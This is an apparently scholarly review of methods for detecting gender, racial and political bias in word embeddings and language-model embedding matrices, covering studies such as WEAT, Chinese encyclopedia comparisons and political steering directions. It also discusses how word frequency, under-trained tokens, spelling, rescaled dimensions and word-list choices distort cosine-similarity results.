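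Li, Meka and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Skin, Digital Bias*, applied WEAT to emojis with different skin tones in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. Their probe is contextual because it uses the last layer's hidden states for each emoji. A static version would face the problem of averaging subword embeddings, since tokenizers split many of these emojis into several tokens, and some tones, including dark ones, need more tokens than others. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026), in *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes*, examined embeddings from BERT (2018) and Llama 2 (2023).

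A WEAT on an open model's embedding matrix takes only a few minutes, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, says that researchers measure word associations with prompts instead because the internal representations of models with many layers are hard to interpret. Missing names were another early obstacle. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* reports that only five of the African American names in the original test were in BERT's vocabulary. Ten names can be split into two sets of five in 252 ways, so even a perfect separation of the two groups gives a p-value of 0.004. Newer vocabularies are several times larger and may contain more of the names, so the test may be worth running again.

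## Ideological content in word vectors

Researchers have also looked for political ideology in vectors, but rarely in a language model's embedding matrix. Most studies of static embeddings trained separate word2vec vectors on each body of text they compared, and most studies of language models used hidden states. Neither kind of result transfers directly to a language model's embedding matrix.

### What makes an association ideological

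Word vectors have ideological content if they contain associations that are typical of people with one political outlook but not another. *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2022) divides this content into semantic and indexical associations. For example, US conservatives often portray immigrants as criminals, while liberals tend to portray them as victims, so "immigrants" may be close to "criminals" in vectors trained on conservative text. That closeness is a semantic association, which cosine similarity can measure. The connection between that closeness and conservatism is an indexical association, and finding it requires outside information about who writes this way.

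Topic and sentiment are easy to mistake for ideology. "Immigrants" may be close to "Republican" only because both words appear in political news. "War" is probably close to unpleasant words in text of every political persuasion. Sentiment becomes ideological when it differs between political camps, for example if "unions" is closer to pleasant words in left-wing newspapers than in right-wing ones.

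A model's stated opinions, meaning its answers to political questions, differ from the associations in its word vectors. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had models play a voter or a member of Congress and compared their answers and votes with those of real voters, legislators and Supreme Court justices. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open-weight models in 14 languages and found that their political positions shifted with the language, the wording and the answer format. It concludes that its methods do not reveal a hidden ideology. A static probe avoids these effects, but a model could have "unions" close to "corrupt" in its embedding table and still give answers that favour unions.

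### One group of people under two names

"Undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" have the same denotation, since they refer to the same people, but their connotations differ, and a US politician's choice between them often indicates the politician's party. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, trained word2vec on speeches in Congress from 1981 to 2011 and on news articles from partisan outlets. They joined the words of each phrase with underscores to give it its own vector, then computed the cosine between the two vectors in each such pair.

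| Pair | Speeches about identified bills | All speeches | Partisan news |
|---|---|---|---|
| undocumented workers, illegal aliens | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| estate tax, death tax | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| public option, government-run | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| foreign trade, international trade | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The two trade phrases differ much less in connotation than the others, but their cosines are in the same range. Phrases used by political opponents can therefore be very close to each other, because both occur in discussions of the same policy. Finding that a word is close to "illegal aliens" doesn't show that the text expresses a hard-line view on immigration.

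The absolute values are hard to interpret, however. "Political speech" and "campaign spending" have a cosine of 0.99 in the news vectors, although they don't mean the same thing. Webson and colleagues list no unrelated pairs for comparison, so part of these high cosines could come from a component that all the word vectors share.

Connotation also affects the vectors. Webson and colleagues labelled each word with the party that used it most. For strongly partisan words in the speeches about bills, 76% of the ten nearest neighbours had the same party label. For randomly chosen words, the figure was 70%, only six percentage points lower.

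They trained a network to split each vector into a denotation part, which should carry no information about party, and a connotation part, which should carry as little as possible about the subject. In the vectors from all speeches, the cosine between "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" rose from 0.95 to 0.98 in the denotation part and fell to −0.33 in the connotation part. The method worked less reliably with the smaller set of speeches. When the network used policy topics as labels for denotation, the cosine for this pair instead fell in the denotation part and rose in the connotation part.

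Removing connotation also made search results less relevant. Webson and colleagues built a search engine on the news vectors, and 57% of its results for right-leaning queries came from right-leaning sources. With the denotation vectors, the results were almost balanced, but in a sample of ten queries, the share of relevant documents among the top ten results fell from 78% to 37%. The researchers attribute this drop to the lack of denotation labels for the news articles. A word's politics and its subject may also be too closely connected to separate cleanly.

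A language model's embedding matrix doesn't even allow the first of these measurements, because it has no row for "illegal aliens". Averaging the phrase's subword vectors would mix in other uses of the two words, such as illegal parking, illegal downloads and the aliens of science fiction.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Training separate vectors on each corpus avoids some of these problems, because researchers can compare the same word across corpora. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) did this with Chinese-language Wikipedia and its domestic substitute, Baidu Baike. China has blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia completely since 2015. Baidu Baike reviews edits before publication and allows only state media as sources on sensitive subjects. It is about 16 times larger than Chinese-language Wikipedia, which makes it attractive as training data.

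Yang and Roberts used existing word2vec vectors trained on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm. They centred each set and scaled every dimension to the same spread. For most of their ten political categories, they picked one representative word, took its 50 nearest neighbours in each set, and had native speakers remove those that didn't fit. They then scored each word's association with two pairs of attribute lists. One pair, based on Chinese state propaganda, contrasted words for stability and prosperity with words for chaos and decline. The other came from a general dictionary of positive and negative words.

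The effect size is like that of a WEAT, except that the two target sets contain the same words from different corpora. A negative value means that Baidu Baike is less favourable than Wikipedia.

| Category | Expected sign | Propaganda words | General evaluative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | − | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | − | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Election | − | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Collective action | − | −0.66 | −0.09 |
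| Figures the Party denounces | − | −0.91 | 0.50 |
| Social control | + | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | + | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Chinese Communist Party | + | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events | + | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Figures the Party praises | + | 0.59 | 1.17 |

Eighteen of the 20 effects have the expected sign, and 14 have p-values of 0.05 or less. Vectors trained on the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, differ from those trained on Wikipedia in mostly similar ways. I find this convincing evidence that the two encyclopedias present politics differently, although the results for several individual categories depend on the attribute list.

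The main exception is denounced figures, such as dissidents, who are associated with more positive general words in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts suspect that censorship has left too little text about them to form any clear association. Of 18 such figures, 12 have more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia is much smaller. A static probe can therefore miss censorship by omission, because a name that rarely appears has a noisy vector rather than one close to negative words.

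Yang and Roberts also trained classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative, changing only the word vectors. Overall accuracy was nearly the same with vectors from either encyclopedia. But classifiers using Baidu Baike vectors rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and headlines about figures the Party praises more positively. One of them gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy too.

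Larger differences in the vectors did not predict larger effects on the classifiers. The Communist Party had the largest effect sizes in the table, but headlines about it showed little or no difference. Freedom had one of the largest effects on headlines, although its effect size with the general evaluative words was close to zero.

The design can't isolate censorship as the cause. Yang and Roberts acknowledge that the two encyclopedias also have different contributors, and that censorship itself influences who contributes and what they know. They treat Wikipedia as the closest available approximation to an uncensored Baidu Baike. They also ask what an unbiased attitude to democracy or surveillance would look like in a set of vectors, but have no answer.

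### Forty-seven news outlets

Rozado and al-Gharbi (2021), in *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms*, applied the same idea to 27 million articles from 47 US news outlets, with separate word2vec vectors for each outlet. They built six semantic axes from left to right. One used ideological terms such as "liberal" and "conservative", another used party names, and the other four used the names of presidents, senators, journalists and other public figures.

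They then projected 526 positive and negative words for personality traits onto each axis. An outlet's score is the correlation between whether a word is positive and where it lies on the axis. Positive words tended to lie towards the left-wing end in vectors from left-leaning outlets and towards the right-wing end in vectors from right-leaning outlets. The scores correlated with human ratings of the outlets' politics at above 0.7. Rozado and al-Gharbi tried 19 word lists and used the one that best matched the human ratings, though the others gave similar results.

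The agreement among the six axes is reassuring because they consist of different words. If the pattern came from an accidental meaning of "liberal" or "conservative", the axis made of senators' names should not show it.

Negative associations could make an outlet that portrays a group as victims appear hostile to it, because word lists count both "suffering" and "dishonest" as negative. To check this, Rozado and al-Gharbi compared the political axis with axes built from 357 pairs of positive and negative opposites. The negative words that outlets associated with the other side mostly described character, such as "dishonest" and "hostile" for conservatives in left-leaning outlets and "crooked" and "evil" for liberals in right-leaning ones.

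Some individual associations were still ambiguous. In one left-leaning outlet, "illegal" was strongly associated with conservatives. The outlet may have accused conservatives of breaking the law or reported their concern about illegal immigration. There is also no known neutral point. If one party really had more scandals, accurate reporting would associate it with more negative words.

### Why a mixture is harder to read

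These studies compare embedding tables that the same algorithm produced from different corpora, so the differences they find must come largely from the text. A language model trained on all the corpora together has a single embedding table, whose ideological content can't be inferred from the separate tables.

Suppose "conservative" has an association score of 0.10 in favour of pleasantness in right-leaning text and −0.10 in left-leaning text. An embedding table trained on equal amounts of both has a single row for the word, and its score may be close to 0. A model trained on politically neutral text could have the same score, but the two models would probably behave differently. The one trained on partisan text could use the surrounding words to continue a passage in keeping with its political leaning, and the row for "conservative" would not show this.

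A score other than 0 would also be difficult to attribute. It could reflect the slant of most of the text, but outsiders rarely know how much text each source contributes or how the developer filters it. Even a single outlet's corpus is partly a mixture. Rozado and al-Gharbi mention that outlets on both sides print reports from news agencies, which may have made the right-leaning outlets look more moderate. Yang and Roberts expect the differences they found to also affect pretrained language models such as BERT, but they did not test this.

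### The liberal–conservative scale that was left out

A researcher could build a liberal–conservative axis in a language model's embedding matrix. The study by Kozlowski and colleagues was a natural place to try this, since it compared positions on semantic axes with survey ratings. Their survey included a liberal–conservative scale, but they dropped it because the ratings varied too much for reliable estimates.

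People may not agree on how liberal "winter" or "army" is, and with about 24 ratings per word, such disagreement can add a lot of noise to each word's average. To take invented but plausible figures, if ratings of one word had a standard deviation of 2 points, its average would have a standard error of about 0.4. If the true averages of different words also had a standard deviation of about 0.4, half of the variance between the measured averages would be noise.

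The omission means that nobody has checked a political axis against this survey in the way Kozlowski and colleagues checked the kind–cruel axis, so the accuracy of a political axis is unknown. The omission is not evidence that embedding matrices lack a political direction.

An axis built from single words has a further problem, because those words can have several meanings. In *Political Vector Projector*, Webson projected US senators onto an axis from "conservative" to "liberal". But a "conservative estimate" is a cautious one, a "liberal helping" is a large one, and in much of Europe a liberal is someone who favours free markets. The difference between the two vectors combines all these contrasts, so a word like "cautious" could fall at the conservative end without any connection to politics.

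Averaging over ten pairs of opposites, as Kozlowski and colleagues did for their other scales, would help, but good political pairs are scarce. "Left" and "right" are also directions, and "progressive" also describes diseases. Party names are more specific but tie the axis to one country. Politicians' names worked well for Rozado and al-Gharbi, but a language model's tokenizer splits many of them, and a surname like "Paul" is also a first name. Even with good pairs, a single axis may not be enough. Gordon, Babaeianjelodar and Matthews (2020), in *Studying Political Bias via Word Embeddings*, point out that political bias is more complicated than two extremes, and suggest adding a second axis from authoritarian to libertarian.

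### Political directions in hidden states

Contextual probes avoid many of these difficulties because they can use whole names and sentences, and can learn a direction from labelled examples. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three small chat models, including Llama 2 7B, to write a statement by each of 552 US politicians. They recorded the outputs of the attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each head, they fitted a linear formula to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score from its output. This score is a standard measure of ideology based on voting records, and runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

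For politicians left out of the fitting, predictions from the best head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores at random, the best heads reached only about 0.15. Non-linear formulas did hardly any better than linear ones.

Much of the 0.85 correlation could come from party membership, because the voting scores of Democrats and Republicans hardly overlap. A probe that separated two equally large parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would have a rank correlation of 0.75. With perfect separation, an overall correlation of 0.85 would mean a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party.

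The models could also have memorized facts about individual politicians. Kim and colleagues tested for something more general by applying the same formulas, without refitting, to prompts about 400 news outlets. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' slant, so the direction is not specific to politicians.

They then added the learned direction to the heads' outputs while the models wrote essays on nine issues. Steering strength correlated with how conservative the essays were, at 0.61 in Llama 2 and just under 0.4 in the other two models. GPT-4o rated the essays, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human raters on a sample. Steering worked best for immigration and abortion, and less well for free speech and trust in science.

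The most predictive heads were mostly in the middle layers, which suggests that a static probe would miss much of this information. The model may first have to combine the tokens of a name and retrieve what it has learned about the person. The direction mainly represents whose perspective the model is writing from. A model needs such a direction to imitate both Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz convincingly, whatever opinions it gives when asked for its own.

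In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single left–right direction mixes up different issues. In a plot of hidden states from Llama 3 8B, the right-leaning economic concept of the market overlapped with the left-leaning civil concept of liberty. A probe that learned only "left" and "right" could misclassify an argument for civil liberties as one for free markets. Hu and colleagues therefore learned separate directions for four political dimensions in eight open models. These directions detected political leanings in new kinds of text and could steer the models' answers.

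Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, steered a model along a direction learned, like Kim and colleagues', from voting scores, and tested it on several political tasks. The effect carried over well to detecting political bias in text, but less well to simulating how people vote. Zhang concludes that models represent ideology in several partly separate structures. But simulated voting may also depend on factors other than ideology, such as a voter's age or region, which would weaken the effect even if there were only one structure. Steering towards liberal and conservative positions had unequal effects, and a later thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026), links the asymmetries in simulated voting to post-training.

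Hofmann and colleagues had earlier found political directions without any political labels. They used BERT to compute an average hidden state for each of about 1,000 political terms in each of several hundred political forums on Reddit. Because forums that share many users tend to have similar politics, they trained a network to predict from these vectors which forums share users, while penalizing it for every dimension it used. The network needed only 6 to 19 of BERT's 768 dimensions, depending on the year, to be almost as accurate as with all of them. Pairs such as "autocratic" and "democratic" or "biased" and "impartial" were prominent in these dimensions, while pairs such as "north" and "south" were not.

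In 2013, a classifier using only these dimensions could distinguish a socialist forum from a conservative one with 95% accuracy. By 2019, its accuracy had fallen to 62%, but a classifier using all 768 dimensions still reached 84%. The left–right information was still in the vectors, but it no longer explained which forums shared users. Hofmann and colleagues found that the remaining dimensions separated Donald Trump's supporters from his opponents. The main political contrast in a corpus can change within a few years, and an axis built from a fixed list of words might miss the change.

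### Does the matrix associate "AI" with evil?

In a note on the Effective Altruism Forum, Milan Weibel describes a model's embedding matrix as "a machine ontology" and suggests that its associations influence everything the model computes. It would presumably be bad if a model associated AI with evil and was then told in a prompt that it was an AI. Weibel asked whether anyone had looked into this, and suggested computing cosine similarities and running evaluations. Nobody seems to have published such a test, but it is a good example of what a fair static probe requires.

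The simplest version would compare the cosine between "AI" and "evil" with the cosine between "AI" and "good". But "good" is much more frequent than "evil" and occurs in phrases like "good morning", so frequency alone could make the cosines differ. The best row for "AI" is the capitalized token with a leading space, since the lowercase "ai" is also a word in Italian and French. "Robot" and "chatbot" are useful additions if they are single tokens. "Artificial intelligence" would require averaging the vectors of its tokens.

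Suitable pairs of opposites include "evil" and "good", "wicked" and "virtuous", "cruel" and "kind", and "malicious" and "benevolent", if each word is a single token in the model. "Dangerous" and "safe" should form a separate axis, because people can discuss whether AI is dangerous without thinking it is evil. The tester should also check whether "AI" still leans towards evil after removing the general good–bad direction.

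Control words matter most. If the axis works, "demon" and "murderer" should land at the evil end and "saint" at the good end. "Software", "internet" and "nuclear" would show whether other technology words share any lean found in "AI", and "TV" and "PC" would show whether other abbreviations do. The tester should match these words to "AI" in frequency as far as possible, centre the vectors, and report which table they come from.

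Suppose "AI" has a position of −0.04 on the axis, where negative means evil. If twenty control words for technology average −0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.02, "AI" has a typical position for a technology word. If they average 0.03 with the same standard deviation, "AI" is 3.5 standard deviations below them, which would show that its vector in the table lies unusually far toward evil for a technology word.

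Even so, it would mainly show that "AI" and words for evil occur in similar contexts in the training text. Films about murderous robots would have this effect, but so would articles arguing that AI is not evil, because cosine similarity doesn't measure whether a text asserts or denies the association. It also wouldn't show that the model applies the association to itself, since "AI" has the same embedding row in a film review as in a prompt that introduces the model as a helpful AI assistant.

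A tester could check whether the association matters by adapting the experiment in which Kozlowski and colleagues moved the row for "winter". The tester would move the row for "AI" along the axis until it matched the average of the control words, then compare the model's answers before and after the move, telling it both times that it is an AI. Moving the row equally far in random directions would show how much any change of that size affects the answers. If moving "AI" towards "good" had no more effect than the random shifts, the association in the table would probably be harmless, at least for the questions in the test.

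## Errors that cosine similarity can introduce

The proposed test of "AI" and "evil" needed control words of similar frequency because word frequency can change a cosine regardless of how people use the words. Spelling, the scale of the dimensions and the choice of comparison words can also change it. These errors cancel out in a comparison if they affect every word equally, but if they affect one group of words more than another, the result can look just like a stereotype.

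### Word frequency

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) tested whether word frequency alone can produce a gender score. They put all 1.7 billion words of the English Wikipedia in random order. In the shuffled text, "nurse" is as common as before but occurs near "her" only as often as chance predicts, so a sound measure should find no gender associations. They trained word2vec and GloVe vectors on five such shuffles and computed each word's association score using eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", and eight male words, such as "he" and "son".

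More frequent words leaned further towards the male words, with large effects above roughly 10,000 occurrences. GloVe also put rare words on the female side. This is probably because "he" occurs 11.8 million times in this text and "she" only 3.5 million times. If vectors partly encode frequency, a very common word resembles "he" simply because both are common.

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted random sentences containing "he" until about 1,000,000, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences of the word were left. This hardly affected the frequency of "she" or the kinds of context in which "he" appears, but in GloVe it reversed the order of some words by gender score. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". Scores for African against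 European and for rich against poor shifted similarly. The link between frequency and similarity persisted in all 78 combinations of training settings they tried, and when they used Euclidean distance instead of cosine.

Valentini and colleagues propose a score based on word counts instead, the natural logarithm of P(*x* | *A*) / P(*x* | *B*), where P(*x* | *A*) is the probability of finding word *x* near the words in list *A*. If "nurse" makes up 0.02% of the words near female terms and 0.005% of those near male terms, the ratio is 4 and the score is 1.39. In shuffled text, this score showed no clear dependence on frequency, only a slight male lean throughout. But it misses indirect associations through synonyms, and it requires the training text, which most developers of open-weight models don't release. Researchers who have only the embedding table can instead choose words of similar frequency.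 A token's number in the vocabulary roughly indicates its frequency, as in Zhang and colleagues' estimates of Chinese spam.

In hidden states, the error goes the other way, and cosine understates the similarity of frequent words. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, 2022) took pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in a sentence about camping gear and one about sound, and computed the cosine between the word's two BERT hidden states. For the most frequent words, human judges said the word had the same meaning in 54% of the pairs. The cosine cutoff that best matched human judgements overall classified only 25% of them that way. The hidden states of a frequent word are more spread out, which probably lowers their cosines.

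A row in an embedding matrix has no such spread, so this finding doesn't carry over to static probes, but it does mean that a static and a contextual probe of the same words can have frequency errors of opposite sign. Correcting for frequency by adding it to a linear prediction of human similarity ratings raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%. The survey *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) reports that a later method fixed the problem by discounting a vector's length by the word's frequency.

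All this evidence on static vectors comes from word2vec and its relatives. Nobody seems to have run the shuffling experiment on a language model's embedding matrix, which would require training a model on shuffled text. But the matrix's rows do encode token frequency. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, compared simple properties of the rows in OLMo, an open model whose training text is public, with the number of times each token occurred in that text. They found a strong correlation over the entire range, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones.

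### Tokens the model has barely seen

The error is most extreme for tokens that hardly ever occur in the model's training text. Many of them, like the Chinese spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary, were common in the tokenizer's training text but rare in the model's. Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 under-trained tokens in GPT-J and 103 in Phi-2, which both reuse GPT-2's tokenizer. They confirmed 10 in GPT-NeoX, whose developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same text.

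In an unembedding matrix, or the single table of a tied model, the rows of such tokens all drift in a similar direction, as Gao and colleagues showed for rare words, so a fragment of a username and a scrap of computer code can look like near-synonyms. In the input table of an untied model, the row of such a token receives no corrections. It keeps its random starting value unless the developers use weight decay (a routine shrinking of weights during training), which moves it towards zero. Cosine similarity ignores length, so even a row of length 0.001 gives a definite-looking result.

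Land and Bartolo use these effects to find under-trained tokens. For tied models, they average the rows of tokens known to be unused and look for other rows close to that average. For untied models, they look for unusually short input rows. They then prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and count a token as under-trained if its probability never reaches 1%. Typically 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary fails this test, but the share was 1.2% in Gemma 2B and 1.6% in Qwen1.5 32B. When they tested nearly all of OLMo's tokens, 191 failed, of which 175 were in the 2% shortlist.

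The method for tied models needs tokens that are certain to be unused. *MUTANT* (2025) provides them by adding dummy tokens to the vocabulary before training. It compared two tokenizers in otherwise similar tied models and found far fewer under-trained tokens when the last tenth of the vocabulary consisted of multi-word phrases instead of more word fragments.

Land and Bartolo's results also support the suspicion that Gemma's old spellings cluster because they were rare in training, not because its training data included many old books. They found many under-trained tokens containing the long s in the first Gemma models, which have the same vocabulary as the one Miyashita studied. Miyashita also suggests that Qwen's tight clusters of Korean characters come from a large amount of Korean text, but Land and Bartolo found Korean characters in an earlier Qwen vocabulary that never occur in normal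 writing.

A rare slur may lie close to the names of a minority group only because the model saw few examples of either. This problem affects rare names, slurs, neopronouns and words from smaller languages, which are often the subject of bias probes, but not common adjectives and job titles. It makes sense to remove under-trained tokens before measuring anything.

### Spelling and script

Two words can also be close because they are spelled alike. The blog post *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings* trained a linear classifier for each letter of the alphabet to recognize tokens that begin with it. Each classifier defines a direction in the embedding space, and the post predicted a token's first letter by choosing the direction with the highest cosine similarity to the token's embedding. This was correct for about 98.7% of tokens, compared with 96.7% when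 GPT-J itself was prompted for the first letter.

Some of this accuracy could come from memorization, since each classifier has more than 4,000 parameters and the post seems to have tested them on tokens they were trained on. But GPT-J does appear to use the directions. With the correct letter's direction removed from a token's row, it named the wrong first letter for about 5.5% of tokens, and half of those wrong answers were the token's second letter.

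The 98.7% figure comes from a search for the directions that best reveal spelling, and a typical row points only very slightly towards the right one. The first letter therefore probably contributes almost nothing to an ordinary cosine between "nurse" and "woman". Nor does the figure mean that a token's nearest neighbours usually share its first letter.

The post found similar directions for endings, capital letters and leading spaces. Spelling matters more when a whole word list shares it. If a list of unpleasant words contains "unkind", "unfair" and "unjust" while the pleasant list has no common prefix, the average of the unpleasant words will partly represent the letters "un". Harmless words such as "uncle", "under" and "unit" are a suitable control. If they are also more similar to the unpleasant list than to the pleasant one, spelling contributes to the result. Script can have an even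 larger effect. Miyashita describes the Korean clusters in Qwen as tokens that share a writing system but not a meaning, so a comparison of Korean and English names with English adjectives could mostly measure the difference between alphabets.

### Rescaled dimensions

Two versions of the same model can produce identical output but give different cosines for the same pair of words, so the cosine may not have a definite value. This is a more fundamental problem than the preceding errors, which make a cosine reflect the wrong property of a word.

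Most current models rescale the last hidden state to a standard length and then multiply each entry by a learned number called the gain. Suppose the normalized state is the two-dimensional vector (*a*, *b*) and the gain is (3, 1). The unembedding matrix then receives (3*a*, *b*), and two tokens with the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) get the scores 3*a* + *b* and 3*a* − *b*. The cosine between the rows is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the tokens seem unrelated even though their scores share the term 3*a*.

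If we multiply the matrix by the gain in advance and set the gain to (1, 1), the rows become (3, 1) and (3, −1). The scores are still 3*a* + *b* and 3*a* − *b*, so every probability stays the same, but the cosine between the rows is now (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

This is a standard manipulation. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) moves gains into the next layer's weights as part of a scheme for training models jointly without revealing their weights. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) analyses the product of the unembedding matrix and the gain rather than the matrix alone. The effect depends on how uneven the gains are. With a gain of (1.1, 1), the cosine in the example would rise only from 0 to about 0.10.

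In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved a more general version for simple linear models, such as those that recommend films. These models predict a user's choices from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Doubling one dimension of all the item vectors and halving it in all the user vectors does not affect the predictions, but it changes the cosines between items. If training penalizes only the product of the user and item matrices, every such rescaling is an equally good solution. In the extreme case, one solution gives a cosine of 0 between any two different items.

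The proof also shows that the problem disappears if training penalizes the size of each table separately, as weight decay does. There is then only one solution apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. This makes the cosines reproducible, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether cosines are the best measure of similarity. They only conjecture that deep models have the same problem or a worse one.

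Miyashita defends cosines between rows of the unembedding matrix by pointing out that the model itself computes dot products with these rows. By this argument, two rows that point the same way should belong to tokens that the model treats as interchangeable. The worked example shows that this defence is incomplete, because the model's treatment of the two tokens is the same in both versions, but their cosine is 0 in one and 0.8 in the other.

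A good reason to prefer 0.8 is that it equals the correlation between the scores 3*a* + *b* and 3*a* − *b* when *a* and *b* vary independently and equally around zero from one context to another. The correlation is high because both scores depend mostly on *a*. The cosine that includes the gain therefore measures how closely two tokens' scores rise and fall together, at least when the normalized hidden states vary equally in all directions. Real hidden states don't, so the result is approximate. Correlating the scores directly over a lot of text resembles a remedy that Steck and colleagues suggest, but it requires running the model and so is no longer a static probe.

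Researchers who probe an unembedding matrix should therefore multiply it by the gain and check whether their result also holds without the gain. In a tied model, the gain affects only the output, so the table with the gain corresponds to its use as an unembedding, and the table without the gain corresponds to its use as an input embedding.

*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) offers a different defence of cosine similarity. It rotates and rescales the space with independent component analysis, a method for finding axes with separate meanings, and writes the cosine as a sum of one contribution per axis. It also tests which axes are statistically significant. This could show, for example, whether "nurse" is close to "woman" because of gender or because both words refer to people. It doesn't answer the objection about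 scale, because the method normally equalizes the variance of the axes first, which changes the cosines.

### Word lists

The results of a bias test depend on the words it compares, however well it measures similarity. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work, and researchers often didn't explain their choices. Some lists contain the stereotype they are meant to detect. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", and one for domestic work includes "mom", so a test of whether words for women are close to words for domestic work would find that they are. A list of unpleasant words includes "cancer" and "poverty", which may occur more often in text about some groups even when the writers aren't disparaging those groups.

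Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list matters by taking six lists that earlier papers had used for women and computing their cosine with an average of unpleasant words. They used word2vec vectors trained on two sets of book reviews, one of romances and one of history and biography. The two genres differed clearly with some lists but hardly at all with others, so a scholar asking which genre portrays women more negatively could reach different conclusions depending on the list. Researchers had used the label "female" both for a list of words like "woman", "girl" and "she" and for a list containing stereotypically female roles such as "nanny" and "socialite".

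Word lists that are too similar to each other also cause errors. Antoniak and Mimno built an axis from each pair of lists, ranked the whole vocabulary along it and measured how far apart the two lists were in the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. Female and male family terms scored 0.91. Two lists of surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans scored 0.05, partly because both contained "Harris" and "Robinson". Finding no racial bias with these lists would not be evidence that the embedding has none.

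The order of the words in the lists can also matter if the method pairs them and takes a principal component, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for gender. Shuffling the gender pairs destroyed the clear gender direction, but shuffling pairs such as "richest" and "poorest" gave a direction that explained more of the variance than the intended pairing did. An axis built from the difference between the lists' averages does not depend on how the words are paired.

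van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the code from the original paper's description and reproduced most of these findings, including the large differences between lists for women. One exception is that similar lists weakened the axis on Wikipedia and New York Times text, but hardly did so on the book reviews.

The corpora were small, which makes their vectors noisy. Embedding rows for common words in a large model should be more stable, but a word list that includes "nanny" is a bad definition of "female" in any model. Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing where a list came from, checking the frequency and parts of speech of its words, comparing it with alternatives, and publishing it in full.

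### Baselines: when most words are "male"

Association scores also need a zero point. *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models* (Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo, University of Victoria) shows what can happen without one. The study scored the 100,000 most frequent words in a GloVe vocabulary with the single-word form of WEAT, using eight female and eight male terms. It labelled a word "female" if its score was positive and "male" if it was negative, however small the score. The vectors came from five text encoders, which run a whole neural network to turn a text into one vector, so the study is not a static probe of an embedding matrix, although its title could suggest this.

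Among the 100 most frequent words, the male share ranged from 38% with OpenAI's encoder to 86% with BGE, an encoder from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Chuthamsatid and colleagues interpret these figures as a male bias in most of the models and the opposite bias in OpenAI's.

A constant offset could produce the same range. Suppose all five encoders rank the words identically from female to male, and the scores are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.010. Shifting every score by 0.011 towards the male terms would make about 86% of words score as male, while a shift of 0.003 towards the female terms would make only 38% do so. Such an offset arises easily in anisotropic vectors, because the component they share is rarely equally close to both lists. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) describes another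 possible cause, "hub" words that have high cosines with a large share of the vocabulary. If "his" is a hub and "hers" is not, most words will score as male.

Chuthamsatid and colleagues also scored 622 words that lie near the names of big technology companies and 1,120 that lie near the names of top universities. The table compares the percentage of words on the male side in each group, which shows how much the baseline matters.

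| Encoder | 100 most frequent | All 100,000 | Near technology companies | Near universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 86% | 46% or 54% | 48% | 47% |
| Cohere | 79% | 67% | 81% | 61% |
| Google | 69% | 71% | 81% | 81% |
| Microsoft | 83% | 86% | 90% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 38% | 37% | 31% | 23% |

(For BGE, the paper's text and its table of counts disagree about the 100,000 words.)

Chuthamsatid and colleagues conclude that university words are associated with men in the Cohere, Google and Microsoft encoders. When these words are compared with all 100,000 words, the association holds only in Google's encoder. University words are less associated with men than the average word is in Cohere's encoder, and no more so in Microsoft's. The result for technology words still holds in Cohere's and Google's encoders, but shrinks to four percentage points in Microsoft's.

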